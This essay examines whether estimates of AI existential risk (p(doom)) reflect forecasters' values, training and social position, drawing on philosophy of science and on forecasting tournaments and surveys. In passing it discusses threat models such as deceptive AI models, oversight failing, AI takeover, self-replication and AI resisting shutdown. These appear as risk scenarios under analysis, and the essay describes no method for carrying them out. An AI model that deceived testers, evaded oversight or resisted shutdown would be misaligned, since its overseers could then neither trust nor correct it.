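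Suppose two engineers agree that a new AI model has a 95% chance of being safe. One thinks that releasing a dangerous model would be four times as bad as holding back a safe one, so she will call the model safe at any probability above 80%. The other thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so he requires a probability above 99%. They disagree about whether to call the model safe, although they agree about the evidence.

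Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. On his view, both engineers should report 95% and let somebody else weigh the consequences and decide about the release. This is probably the best philosophical defence of publishing a p(doom), because an estimate of 10% leaves others to decide whether AI is too dangerous to build.

Jeffrey's view allows values some influence. As Parker points out, what scientists know always depends on what somebody thought worth studying. Jeffrey's followers insist only that once scientists have the evidence, values shouldn't affect how strongly it supports a hypothesis. A field that has studied rogue AI but not welfare offices could still meet this standard if it drew the right conclusions from its lopsided evidence.

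Rudner had already outlined an answer in his paper. Anyone who says the probability is 95% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, which could also be wrong. Suppose a newspaper wants one number from a forecaster who could honestly defend any figure from 3% to 20%. He may say 15% if he mainly fears that governments will do nothing, or 5% if he mainly fears a panic. A strict follower of Jeffrey would say that the forecaster has an exact degree of belief, which he would reveal if he had to bet, and that he should report it. But it is hard to believe that most people who give a p(doom) have such an exact degree of belief, and a bet on extinction wouldn't reveal much because nobody could collect the winnings.

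Rudner's argument doesn't rely on standpoint theory. It would apply even if everyone had the same social position, as long as they disagreed about which mistakes are worse.

From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas revived the argument and extended it to choices scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. *Values and evidence* (Parker and Winsberg, 2017) describes one of her examples, in which a researcher testing whether a chemical causes cancer finds tumours that might or might not be malignant. He may justifiably count the doubtful ones as malignant, because wrongly clearing the chemical would give people cancer. Douglas thinks values may guide a choice like this when nobody knows which method is more accurate, the methods tend to produce different errors, and one kind of error would foreseeably be much worse.

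Jeffrey's followers can reasonably reply that readers can correct for the testers' method. Suppose cautious testers flag every ambiguous transcript of an AI model's behaviour. They catch 95% of deceptive models but also flag 40% of honest ones. Stricter testers catch only 60% of deceptive models but flag 5% of honest ones. A reader who initially gives a model a 10% chance of being deceptive should raise that to about 21% if the cautious testers flag it, and to about 57% if the stricter ones do. The testers chose their methods according to the error they feared most, but a reader who knows both error rates can undo the effect of that choice.

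### Priorities inside a climate model

In 2009 Justin Biddle and Eric Winsberg argued that climate scientists can't make this correction. Climate models calculate the weather on a grid too coarse to show individual clouds, so modellers use simplified formulas for clouds, and the evidence often doesn't settle which formula is best. Researchers then run many models, or one model with many settings, and turn the spread of results into a probability. They might report a 90% chance that the world will warm by two to three degrees this century if emissions continue. Different modelling choices would have changed the spread somewhat, and therefore the probability.

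Winsberg developed the argument in later work, holding that social values settle the choices that evidence leaves open. A modeller may prefer one kind of error to another, as in Douglas's example, or may work harder on what people care about. Droughts get more attention than the average height at which air pressure falls to 200 millibars. Nobody can subtract the effect of these preferences afterwards, because different people made the choices over decades and each choice affected later ones. For example, one formula may stay in a model only because it cancels the errors of another.

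Parker objects that convenience, rather than values, could settle many of these choices. A team may add a particular physical process next because it already has the computer code for it, understands it best, or wants to match what a leading centre has done. Winsberg relied on the general claim that nobody makes such a choice "in a value vacuum", and hadn't examined particular choices to show that values lay behind them. He admitted that the reasons for most of them are now hidden.

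The objection is a good one, but it answers the charge that values shape the models better than the charge that social position does. The code a team has and the processes it understands depend on where its members trained and whom they know. A forecaster who breaks AI catastrophe into the same steps as a well-known report, because he had the report to hand, has made an innocent choice that still reflects his social position.

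Parker also objects that Winsberg concentrates on exact probabilities, which are more precise than climate science can justify. A broad category such as "likely", which the IPCC defines as a probability of at least 66%, will often still apply when a model's output shifts a little. She grants that neither objection defeats his conclusion, and thinks only that he exaggerates the influence of values. She notes that Rudner's older point still applies to broad categories, since someone has to judge that "likely" is accurate enough.

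Three years later, Parker and Winsberg together made a more careful argument. Scientists would like to know p(H | e & B), the probability of a hypothesis H given new evidence e and all their background knowledge B. They can't calculate with everything known about the atmosphere, so they use a model instead and calculate p(H | e & B′), where B′ is a smaller and partly distorted version of B. Which distortions they tolerate depends on what they wanted the model to get right. With other priorities, they would have calculated a different probability from the same knowledge and evidence.

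This influence may give worse forecasts to people whose concerns had low priority. Parker and Winsberg give the example of African countries that have to rely on global weather models built in Europe and North America by people whose main concern wasn't African rainfall. But the influence doesn't make scientists find what they hope to find. If a German weather service puts most of its effort into predicting German rain, that doesn't make its forecasts for Hamburg wetter or drier.

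This argument suggests that if forecasters have modelled a machine takeover carefully and the collapse of institutions carelessly, their figures for collapse will be less reliable. Those figures could be too low, as Loi and colleagues suspect, or too high. The argument does not support the claim critics of p(doom) usually want to make, that forecasters' values push the number up.

According to Parker and Winsberg, an expert who ignores climate models and trusts her own judgement is still influenced by the model builders' priorities, because she learned how the climate behaves partly by working with models. Agreement among several models doesn't prove much if their builders had similar priorities and made the same simplifications. Harding made a similar point about scientists who repeat one another's experiments.

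### What an ideal reasoner would still bring

Parker and Winsberg accept that an ideal Bayesian, with exact beliefs and unlimited computing power, would avoid the problem, because she would use everything she knew and wouldn't need a simplified model. This concession helps defenders of value-free science. Surveyors never measure a field perfectly, but nobody concludes that its area depends on who owns it. The ideal also gives forecasters a useful test. If two forecasters start from the same prior, have the same evidence and differ only in their politics, they should arrive at the same p(doom), and if they don't, at least one has made a mistake.

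Another reason to keep the ideal is political. In a democracy, voters and the people they elect are supposed to decide which risks are worth taking, and experts who build their own preferences into a probability take part of that decision away from them.

But an ideal Bayesian still needs a prior, and two ideal Bayesians could start as far apart as the pair at 1% and 20%. Parker and Winsberg decline to assume that everyone with the same background knowledge should assign the same probability. Someone could therefore remove all values from her estimate and still be reasoning from a particular position.

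In *Beyond values*, Majszak (2025) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that scientists face, and thinks they use a different personal resource to deal with each. Values help them decide what is desirable, such as which subject to study. Tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people acquire by doing a job, helps them judge what is feasible. Intuition helps them judge what is true when the evidence is incomplete. He warns philosophers not to assume that every personal influence on science is a value judgement.

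Majszak takes his examples from climate research. The people who adjust a model's cloud formulas call it an art, and they use years of experience with that model to judge which combination of methods will work. In another example, researchers asked experts how likely various parts of the climate system were to pass a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Models disagreed, so the experts had to combine theory, data and model results in their heads, and two experts with the same values could have given different answers.

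Social position could enter a p(doom) by any of these routes. An alignment researcher who has spent five years training models has a feel for what safety methods can achieve, which she could only have acquired by being hired by a laboratory. A former claimant from the Robodebt scheme has a feel for how long an institution can ignore complaints. Both could draw on this know-how in an estimate without making a value judgement. Majszak adds that know-how tends to be fairly uniform within a research community and may differ between communities, so we might expect estimates to cluster by profession even if every forecaster were neutral.

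This is a problem for Haraway's remedy of stating one's position. A forecaster can tell readers that she fears inaction more than panic, and they can allow for it. But she can't fully explain her know-how, any more than a cyclist can teach a friend to ride by describing it, so she can at most say where she learned it.

### Four safeguards and a sum

Climate modellers have equations, and the closest equivalent in the debate over AI is usually a short multiplication of probabilities. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025), one of the clearest examples, lists four ways humanity might survive.

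- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying us.

They compare the four safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese laid one behind another. Disaster gets through only if the holes in every slice line up, so humanity survives if any one safeguard works. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on through all four. If each has a 50% chance of failing, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each has a 90% chance, it is about 66%.

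Cappelen and colleagues think every safeguard faces serious difficulties. AI is attracting a lot of money and talent, no country can stop a race alone, powerful machines may compete with us for resources, and even a small annual chance that oversight fails will add up over time. They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who sees an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us must still see a 75% chance that alignment or oversight does so in the remaining cases to get the risk down to 5%.

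Multiplying probabilities magnifies small disagreements. A person who gives each of four failures a 40% chance gets a combined probability of 2.6%, while one who gives each a 60% chance gets 13%, five times as much. A gloomy temperament, or a career spent among people who expect the worst, could easily shift each estimate by 20 percentage points without anyone noticing.

The time limit and the definition of doom are choices too. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of any meaningful human choice as doom. Their 6.25% therefore isn't comparable with Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade.

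*What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a commentary on the paper, examines how the safeguards depend on one another. Grossi thinks people will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. Suppose half of the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. If alignment fails, those ways fail too, so the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk of doom rises to 9.4%. If a third of the ways depend on alignment and another third on a ban, the risk rises to 10.4%.

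Cappelen and colleagues define each probability on the assumption that the earlier safeguards have failed, so anyone who really meant 50% had already taken the dependence into account. Grossi's correction applies instead to people who write 50% because they have no idea. Many people do this, though, and most would find it hard to imagine a world where the first three safeguards have failed before estimating the probability for the fourth.

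Grossi also considers what happens if the list is incomplete. One more safeguard that nobody has thought of yet, also with a 50% chance of failing, would halve the risk to 3.1%. Four such safeguards would reduce it to 0.39%. He concludes that nobody can give a sensible figure for the total risk, because nobody can say how many safeguards are missing from the list.

| Assumptions | Probability of doom |
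|---|---|
| Four safeguards, each with a 10% chance of failing | 0.01% |
| Eight safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing | 0.39% |
| Five safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing | 3.1% |
| Four safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing | 6.25% |
| The same four, with oversight partly dependent on alignment | 9.4% |
| Four safeguards, each with a 90% chance of failing | 66% |

With 50% as the default, the answer depends almost entirely on how many items somebody lists and what those items are. Cappelen and colleagues chose to list ways of surviving, any one of which is enough. Somebody else could list four ways for AI to destroy us and give humanity a 50% chance of escaping each. We would have to escape all four, so the risk of doom would be about 94% instead of 6%, even though nobody had learned anything new about AI. The mistake is to treat 50% as a neutral answer, when it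 means something quite different in the two lists.

A list of safeguards also reflects an idea of the danger. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a decisive takeover with a slow accumulation of damage, in which AI weakens economic and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Fairly modest AI might be enough to cause this. Cappelen and colleagues could count such a collapse as a failure of the technical plateau, but the plateau would then be much less likely to hold, because AI would have to stall at a lower level. Someone who has watched an institution decay may well think of this route first, while a programmer may think first of the takeover.

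### No reference class for anyone

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no choice of layers would help. They know of only three ways to convince a sceptic of a probability: appealing to past cases, deriving the figure from a theory, and asking people to trust the forecaster's judgement.

The risk of extinction from an asteroid can be estimated from past frequencies and from physical theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the size rises, so they can estimate how often an impact large enough to cause human extinction would occur, though nobody has seen one. Physicists can work out, partly from nuclear tests, how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin the world's farms. AI has no comparable series of smaller cases,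 and nobody has a tested theory of how a superintelligence would behave. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that forecasters of AI extinction have only judgement to rely on, and no special knowledge that makes their hunches better than anyone else's.

This objection holds whoever the forecasters are. If the nurse, the union organizer and the former Robodebt claimant replaced every alignment researcher on a panel, the new panel would still have no past extinctions to count and no tested theory. The objection applies equally to a forecast of one in a million and a forecast of 10%. A critic who accepts it can't also claim that a more varied panel would produce a number fit for policy, though such a panel might improve the parts of an estimate that concern hospitals or governments.

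They also explain why a good track record wouldn't reveal a tendency to exaggerate small risks. Imagine two forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The first is better, but you would need about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the difference in their Brier scores. With the logarithmic score, another common rule, you would need about a hundred million. A whole community could round small dangers up to 1%, out of caution or habit, without this showing in its record on elections.

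The logarithmic score penalises the opposite mistake heavily, since anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Under both rules, an uncertain forecaster does best to report the average of her range, weighted by how plausible she finds each value. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore not quite right to infer that she should report the high end. If she is 90% sure that the risk is one in a million and gives a 10% chance to its being one in ten, she should report about 1%, even though this may look alarmist to somebody who knows only the hypothesis she favours.

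Values also affect where Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof. They examine reasons why forecasts might be too high and set aside reasons why they might be too low, because high estimates are being used to justify restrictions on people's freedom, and they think those who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers. Cappelen and colleagues instead ask sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. Both are judgements about which mistake would be worse, as Rudner described. One reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase that risk.

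### Deciding what counts as the machine

Many forecasts also depend on a definition of the AI they are about. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that no definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human abilities in every area, can be neutral, because calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". This definition seems to give little weight to unpaid work, such as much of the cleaning and child-rearing that Hartsock wrote about. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed another test, in which a machine must walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee.

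Blili-Hamelin and colleagues apply Rudner's argument to definitions. They think social and political values should openly help decide a definition, and that the people likely to be harmed should have a say, because the definition influences which machines companies build and whom those machines affect. They draw on feminist scholarship and cite Haraway's essay on cyborgs, but they don't explicitly argue from standpoint theory.

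A careless forecaster can distort a p(doom) through the choice of a definition of AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040, to which users gave a 96% chance. The question was really about exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Someone who thinks AGI would bring a 20% risk of catastrophe might multiply the two figures and get 19%. With a more demanding definition, he might give AGI only a 60% chance by 2040 and get 12%. But the actual risk doesn't depend on which definition he picked. A machine that only passes exams is less dangerous, so he should have lowered his 20% when he used the easier definition. If he had been consistent, and had counted the risk from machines that fall short of each definition, both calculations would have given the same total.

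Definitions may have a subtler effect on what people find plausible. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observe that AI researchers commonly treat intelligence as skill at achieving any goal, which makes it easy to imagine a brilliant machine that turns the world into paperclips. If intelligence included judging which goals are worth having, such a machine would count as unintelligent, though it could still kill everyone. A forecaster who had learned the second definition might have been slower to think of the paperclip scenario, and might have put the chance that alignment fails at 30% where others put it at 60%.

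### Possible influence and actual influence

A forecaster's position could make an enormous difference to their p(doom). Reasonable-looking choices about four safeguards can move the answer from well under 1% to more than 60%, and no observation forces anyone to choose one set over another. AI forecasts are easier to inspect than climate models, though, which contain decades of other people's decisions. A reader can see all four of Cappelen and colleagues' inputs and replace any she dislikes, but she can't see why somebody found 50% a natural answer to whether governments would ban a profitable technology.

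There is much less evidence that a forecaster's position has changed particular estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people with a high p(doom) are more likely to take up forecasting, but they don't measure either effect. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find values in definitions without showing that those values changed any forecast. Parker's point about convenience also applies here, since a forecaster may have multiplied four numbers because four were easy to present. Finding out how much position matters in practice would require asking people in different positions the same questions and comparing their answers.

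## Whether estimates vary with who makes them

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran something close to that comparison, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, of whom 32 worked on AI and the rest on nuclear weapons, biology, climate or long-run risks in general. They answered the same questions with the same definitions and dates, so their answers can be compared more directly than the p(doom) estimates in newspapers. Neither the tournament nor the later studies of forecasters were designed to test standpoint theory, so using their results that way is a reinterpretation.

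### The persuasion tournament

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them with a team from their own group, joined a mixed team of experts and superforecasters, and read another team's arguments. The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for distant dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say and scored better for more accurate predictions.

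Rose Hadshar and the institute published the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. In these questions, a catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain alive.

| AI causes | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
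| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts were more pessimistic in general, though AI accounted for much of the difference. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director reports that the experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6%, while the superforecasters put it at 1%. But when the organizers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

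Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind, although participants could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing evidence as Bayesians. It is less puzzling if they were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk that the results would embarrass them. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was, as you might expect of people whose colleagues mostly share their fears.

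The participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts, gave lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar and the institute concede that this may be because superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. If so, the scores, which were used as a proxy for accuracy, partly reflected how familiar superforecasters were with one another's thinking, and they give less reason to prefer the low estimates.

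### Two months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people in April and May 2023, chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were specialists concerned about AI, and eleven were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They searched for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. The concerned group's median estimate of that risk fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

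The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100.

Part of the gap came from a strict definition of existential catastrophe, which counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The institute also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The sceptics' median for that was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, so the ratio between the groups fell from about 170 to 32. Someone can think that AI might kill most people and still find it very unlikely that the survivors would fail to recover for a million years.

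One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether an independent evaluator would conclude before 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They estimated that learning the answer would close only about one percentage point of a gap of roughly twenty. Dylan Matthews's Vox article *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) attributes the rest of the gap to differing views of AI's long-term future and of who bears the burden of proof. The sceptics wanted strong evidence before accepting that something unprecedented would happen, while the concerned group wanted a reason to expect that a new and more capable kind of agent would be safe. The two groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, which the sceptics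 put at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

Matthews infers that the groups can't be disagreeing for lack of information, because if they were, so much exposure to opposing arguments would have changed their views more. That is reasonable, but many of them had probably heard the main arguments before, so familiarity could explain the small change as easily as stubbornness. The institute had also picked people from the two ends of the debate, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how far apart experts and superforecasters usually are.

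### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, several times since 2016. In 2023 they had 2,778 respondents and gave different people different versions of a question about catastrophe. One version asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The change of wording doubled the median within a single profession, even though losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome and so can't be the likelier of the two.

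Wording had an even larger effect on dates. In aggregate, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but they didn't give a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable until 2116. Those dates are now mainly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap shows that differences between surveys can come from the wording of the questions rather than from who answered them.

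When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its standing panel of experts in 2025, *Introducing LEAP* first treated the answers to a question about slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as probabilities. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030, and the institute changed the text after readers objected. Those shares are not probabilities, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives no chance to a majority choosing it.

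Field (2025) examined the beliefs behind such estimates in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses, mainly from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5, but the survey didn't ask for probabilities, despite the paper's title. The answers formed two clusters, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn them off and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. In the opposing view, advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves, and researchers should worry about catastrophe.

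These are correlations between answers, some of them fairly weak, and most respondents didn't fit neatly into one camp. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks.

Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research.

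Worried people could equally be more likely to read about AI safety. Similarly, people who can define a "trine" are more likely to believe in astrology, but this doesn't suggest that sceptics doubt astrology because they know too little about it. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so one accounts statistically for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field also had respondents read one of four short articles, assigned at random, and their opinions barely changed. This was the only part of the survey that could have shown knowledge causing concern, although a short article is a poor substitute for years of reading.

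The safety researchers differed most from the other groups. On average they rated the claim that people overstate catastrophic risks at 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But there were only about ten of them, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field carried out the survey. Field collected no personal information, so the results can't show whether sex, class or nationality were related to the answers.

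### Forums, careers and prizes

If safety researchers do think differently from other AI researchers, their community may be part of the reason. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe how that community holds together, starting with an imaginary computer science student who wants to use her skills ethically. She joins a student group that reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online forums about the future of AI, decides on a career in reducing its risks, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers that members of the community post on those forums.

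Ahmed and colleagues argue that building a community and producing knowledge reinforce each other in AI safety. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might choose a safety career because of a high forecast of AI risk, and organizers of forecasting surveys might later count her as an expert. A prize can attract newcomers to questions that the funder already considers important. In 2022 the Future Fund, which depended on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk in either direction. The prizes rewarded dissent, but entrants still had to argue in terms the fund found convincing.

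They draw on the sociology of epistemic cultures, the practices through which a field comes to accept something as knowledge, rather than on standpoint theory. Their qualitative analysis covers the four settings, and they chose not to examine neighbouring communities, such as AI ethics researchers, in any depth. Without a comparison it is hard to know how unusual AI safety is, because other fields, such as cardiology, also have mentors, conferences and prizes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points to one difference, which is that people worried about extinction built much of their intellectual life outside universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result. But a description of how beliefs circulate can't show how many people raised their p(doom) after joining the community.

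### Whose forecasts of progress were wrong

Some of these groups' shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

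That last result favours the experts' view by a factor of 3.7. Multiplying the factors for all four measures gives about 65, but all four reflect the same surprisingly fast improvement in language models, so their combined weight is probably much closer to that of a single result.

The experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. The institute puts the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity at $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Specialists in both AI and climate technology tended to expect their own technology to succeed, but this made their forecasts more accurate only in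 AI. Antony's account of bias would lead us to expect this, since she judges a bias by how well it suits its environment.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and a simple rule that extended existing trends was more accurate than the typical member of either group. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

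Since then superforecasters have largely caught up with the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), members of the standing panel again forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047, three years before the median expert. (AGI here means AI that can beat a strong professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at reasonable cost.) Superforecasters are also more worried than experts about smaller disasters. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion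 of damage, compared with 62% for experts.

The standing panel's membership differs from the tournament's, which may explain part of the change. Still, superforecasters as a group have gone from being clear sceptics about AI progress to predicting slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions, and their class, sex and nationality can't have changed much in four years.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. The median expert on the institute's panel had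 expected 75% by 2030.

On this evidence, people further from the AI industry forecast less accurately than people closer to it. Executives' forecasts came closest to what happened, which weakens the case for discounting them because executives profit from excitement about AI. But this doesn't prove that the executives reasoned well. Anyone who habitually guesses high will look like a good forecaster during a period of very fast progress, and the same habit would have produced poor forecasts of the green hydrogen market.

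Being right about the speed of AI progress is also weak evidence of being right about extinction. After the tournament, the organizers asked some participants to suppose that AGI would arrive by 2070. Hadshar and the institute report that the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Most of the relative gap would therefore remain even if every superforecaster accepted that AGI was coming. The groups disagree mainly about what a very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and four years of benchmark scores provide little evidence about either.

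### Three explanations

Two sisters could grow up in the same house, go to the same university, and still disagree about the chance of extinction by 2100. One, who works on AI alignment, might say 20%, while the other, an accountant, might say 1%. As with Hinton and LeCun, what they have in common can't explain the difference. The researcher's colleagues may have persuaded her, or she may have chosen the work because she was already worried.

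When critics of p(doom) say that estimates depend on who makes them, they usually mean social position, and there is some evidence that it matters within a profession. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of AI experts in the United States, nearly two-thirds of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, but only a little over a third of the women did. *Appendix A* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) gives the experts' demographic makeup. The question wasn't about extinction, and women may work in different parts of the field from men, which could explain some of the gap. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, researchers who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in about 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in about 74.

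The direction of the Pew result counts against the argument that affluent white men invented the danger, because adding women to a panel might well raise its p(doom). Research on risk perception has also found a "white male effect", in which white men in the United States rate many hazards as less serious than women and men of other races do.

Professional community is a better explanation for the gap in the tournament, because AI experts and superforecasters differ more obviously in training and in whom they talk to than in class or nationality. Each group could share an outlook that its members rarely have to defend, and the reciprocal scores suggest that superforecasters, at least, know one another's views unusually well.

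However, the tournament's organizers found their experts by contacting organizations that work on existential risk and advertising on blogs and Twitter. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely has little reason to join such an organization, so the experts may have been worried about extinction before they gained their expertise. The climate results fit this explanation, since people who expect little from carbon capture tend not to make a career of it.

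These influences can also work together. If young people have to live in an expensive city on a small stipend to enter AI safety, those from wealthy families will find it easier. A survey could then find that safety researchers are both rich and worried, even if wealth had no effect on anyone's beliefs.

### Who is on the panels

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) provides unusually good data on who answers its surveys. The institute's standing panel had 339 experts in its first three surveys, drawn from computer science, economics, industry and policy. The table compares the experts who answered the first survey with the larger group whose views the institute wanted to represent.

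| Characteristic | Target group | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 77% | 78% |
| Live in North America | 60% | 67% |
| Ties to effective altruism | 14% | 28% |
| Work at a leading AI laboratory | 18% | 8% |

People with ties to effective altruism were twice as common among respondents as in the target group, although "ties" was defined broadly enough to include anyone whose employer had received money from the movement. A survey can be badly distorted when some groups are more willing to answer than others. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people, 200 of whom are worried about extinction, and 40 of the worried people and 60 of the others reply. The response rate is 10%, much like Field's, but worried people make up 40% of respondents, compared with 20% of those invited.

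Murphy and colleagues gave less weight to groups that were overrepresented among respondents and more to those that were underrepresented, and the results hardly changed. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts also gave similar forecasts. These findings count against the idea that profession or membership of effective altruism strongly affects everything a person predicts. But those first surveys were about AI's progress and adoption. The same people might still have disagreed about extinction, since safety researchers in Field's survey differed most sharply from everyone else over the danger.

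The correction also uses as its target the institute's own list of experts, 77% of whom are men. Weighting cannot recover the views of people who were not invited. If the panel has no former Robodebt claimants, for example, it has no answers from them to weight more heavily.

### A study that could separate them

To measure the effect of social position, researchers could ask the same question of people from different backgrounds in each of several professions, then compare answers within and across professions. Suppose AI engineers from wealthy and working-class families give median estimates of 10% and 9%, while economists from wealthy and working-class families give 4% and 3%. Class would then make much less difference than profession. The researchers would also have to vary the wording at random, since two versions of one question used by Grace and colleagues produced a gap of five percentage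 points.

That comparison still couldn't show whether a profession changes its members' minds or attracts people who already agree. Researchers need to question people before they enter the field to find out. An AI safety fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could choose fellows by lottery, and researchers could record every qualified applicant's p(doom) at the start and again two years later.

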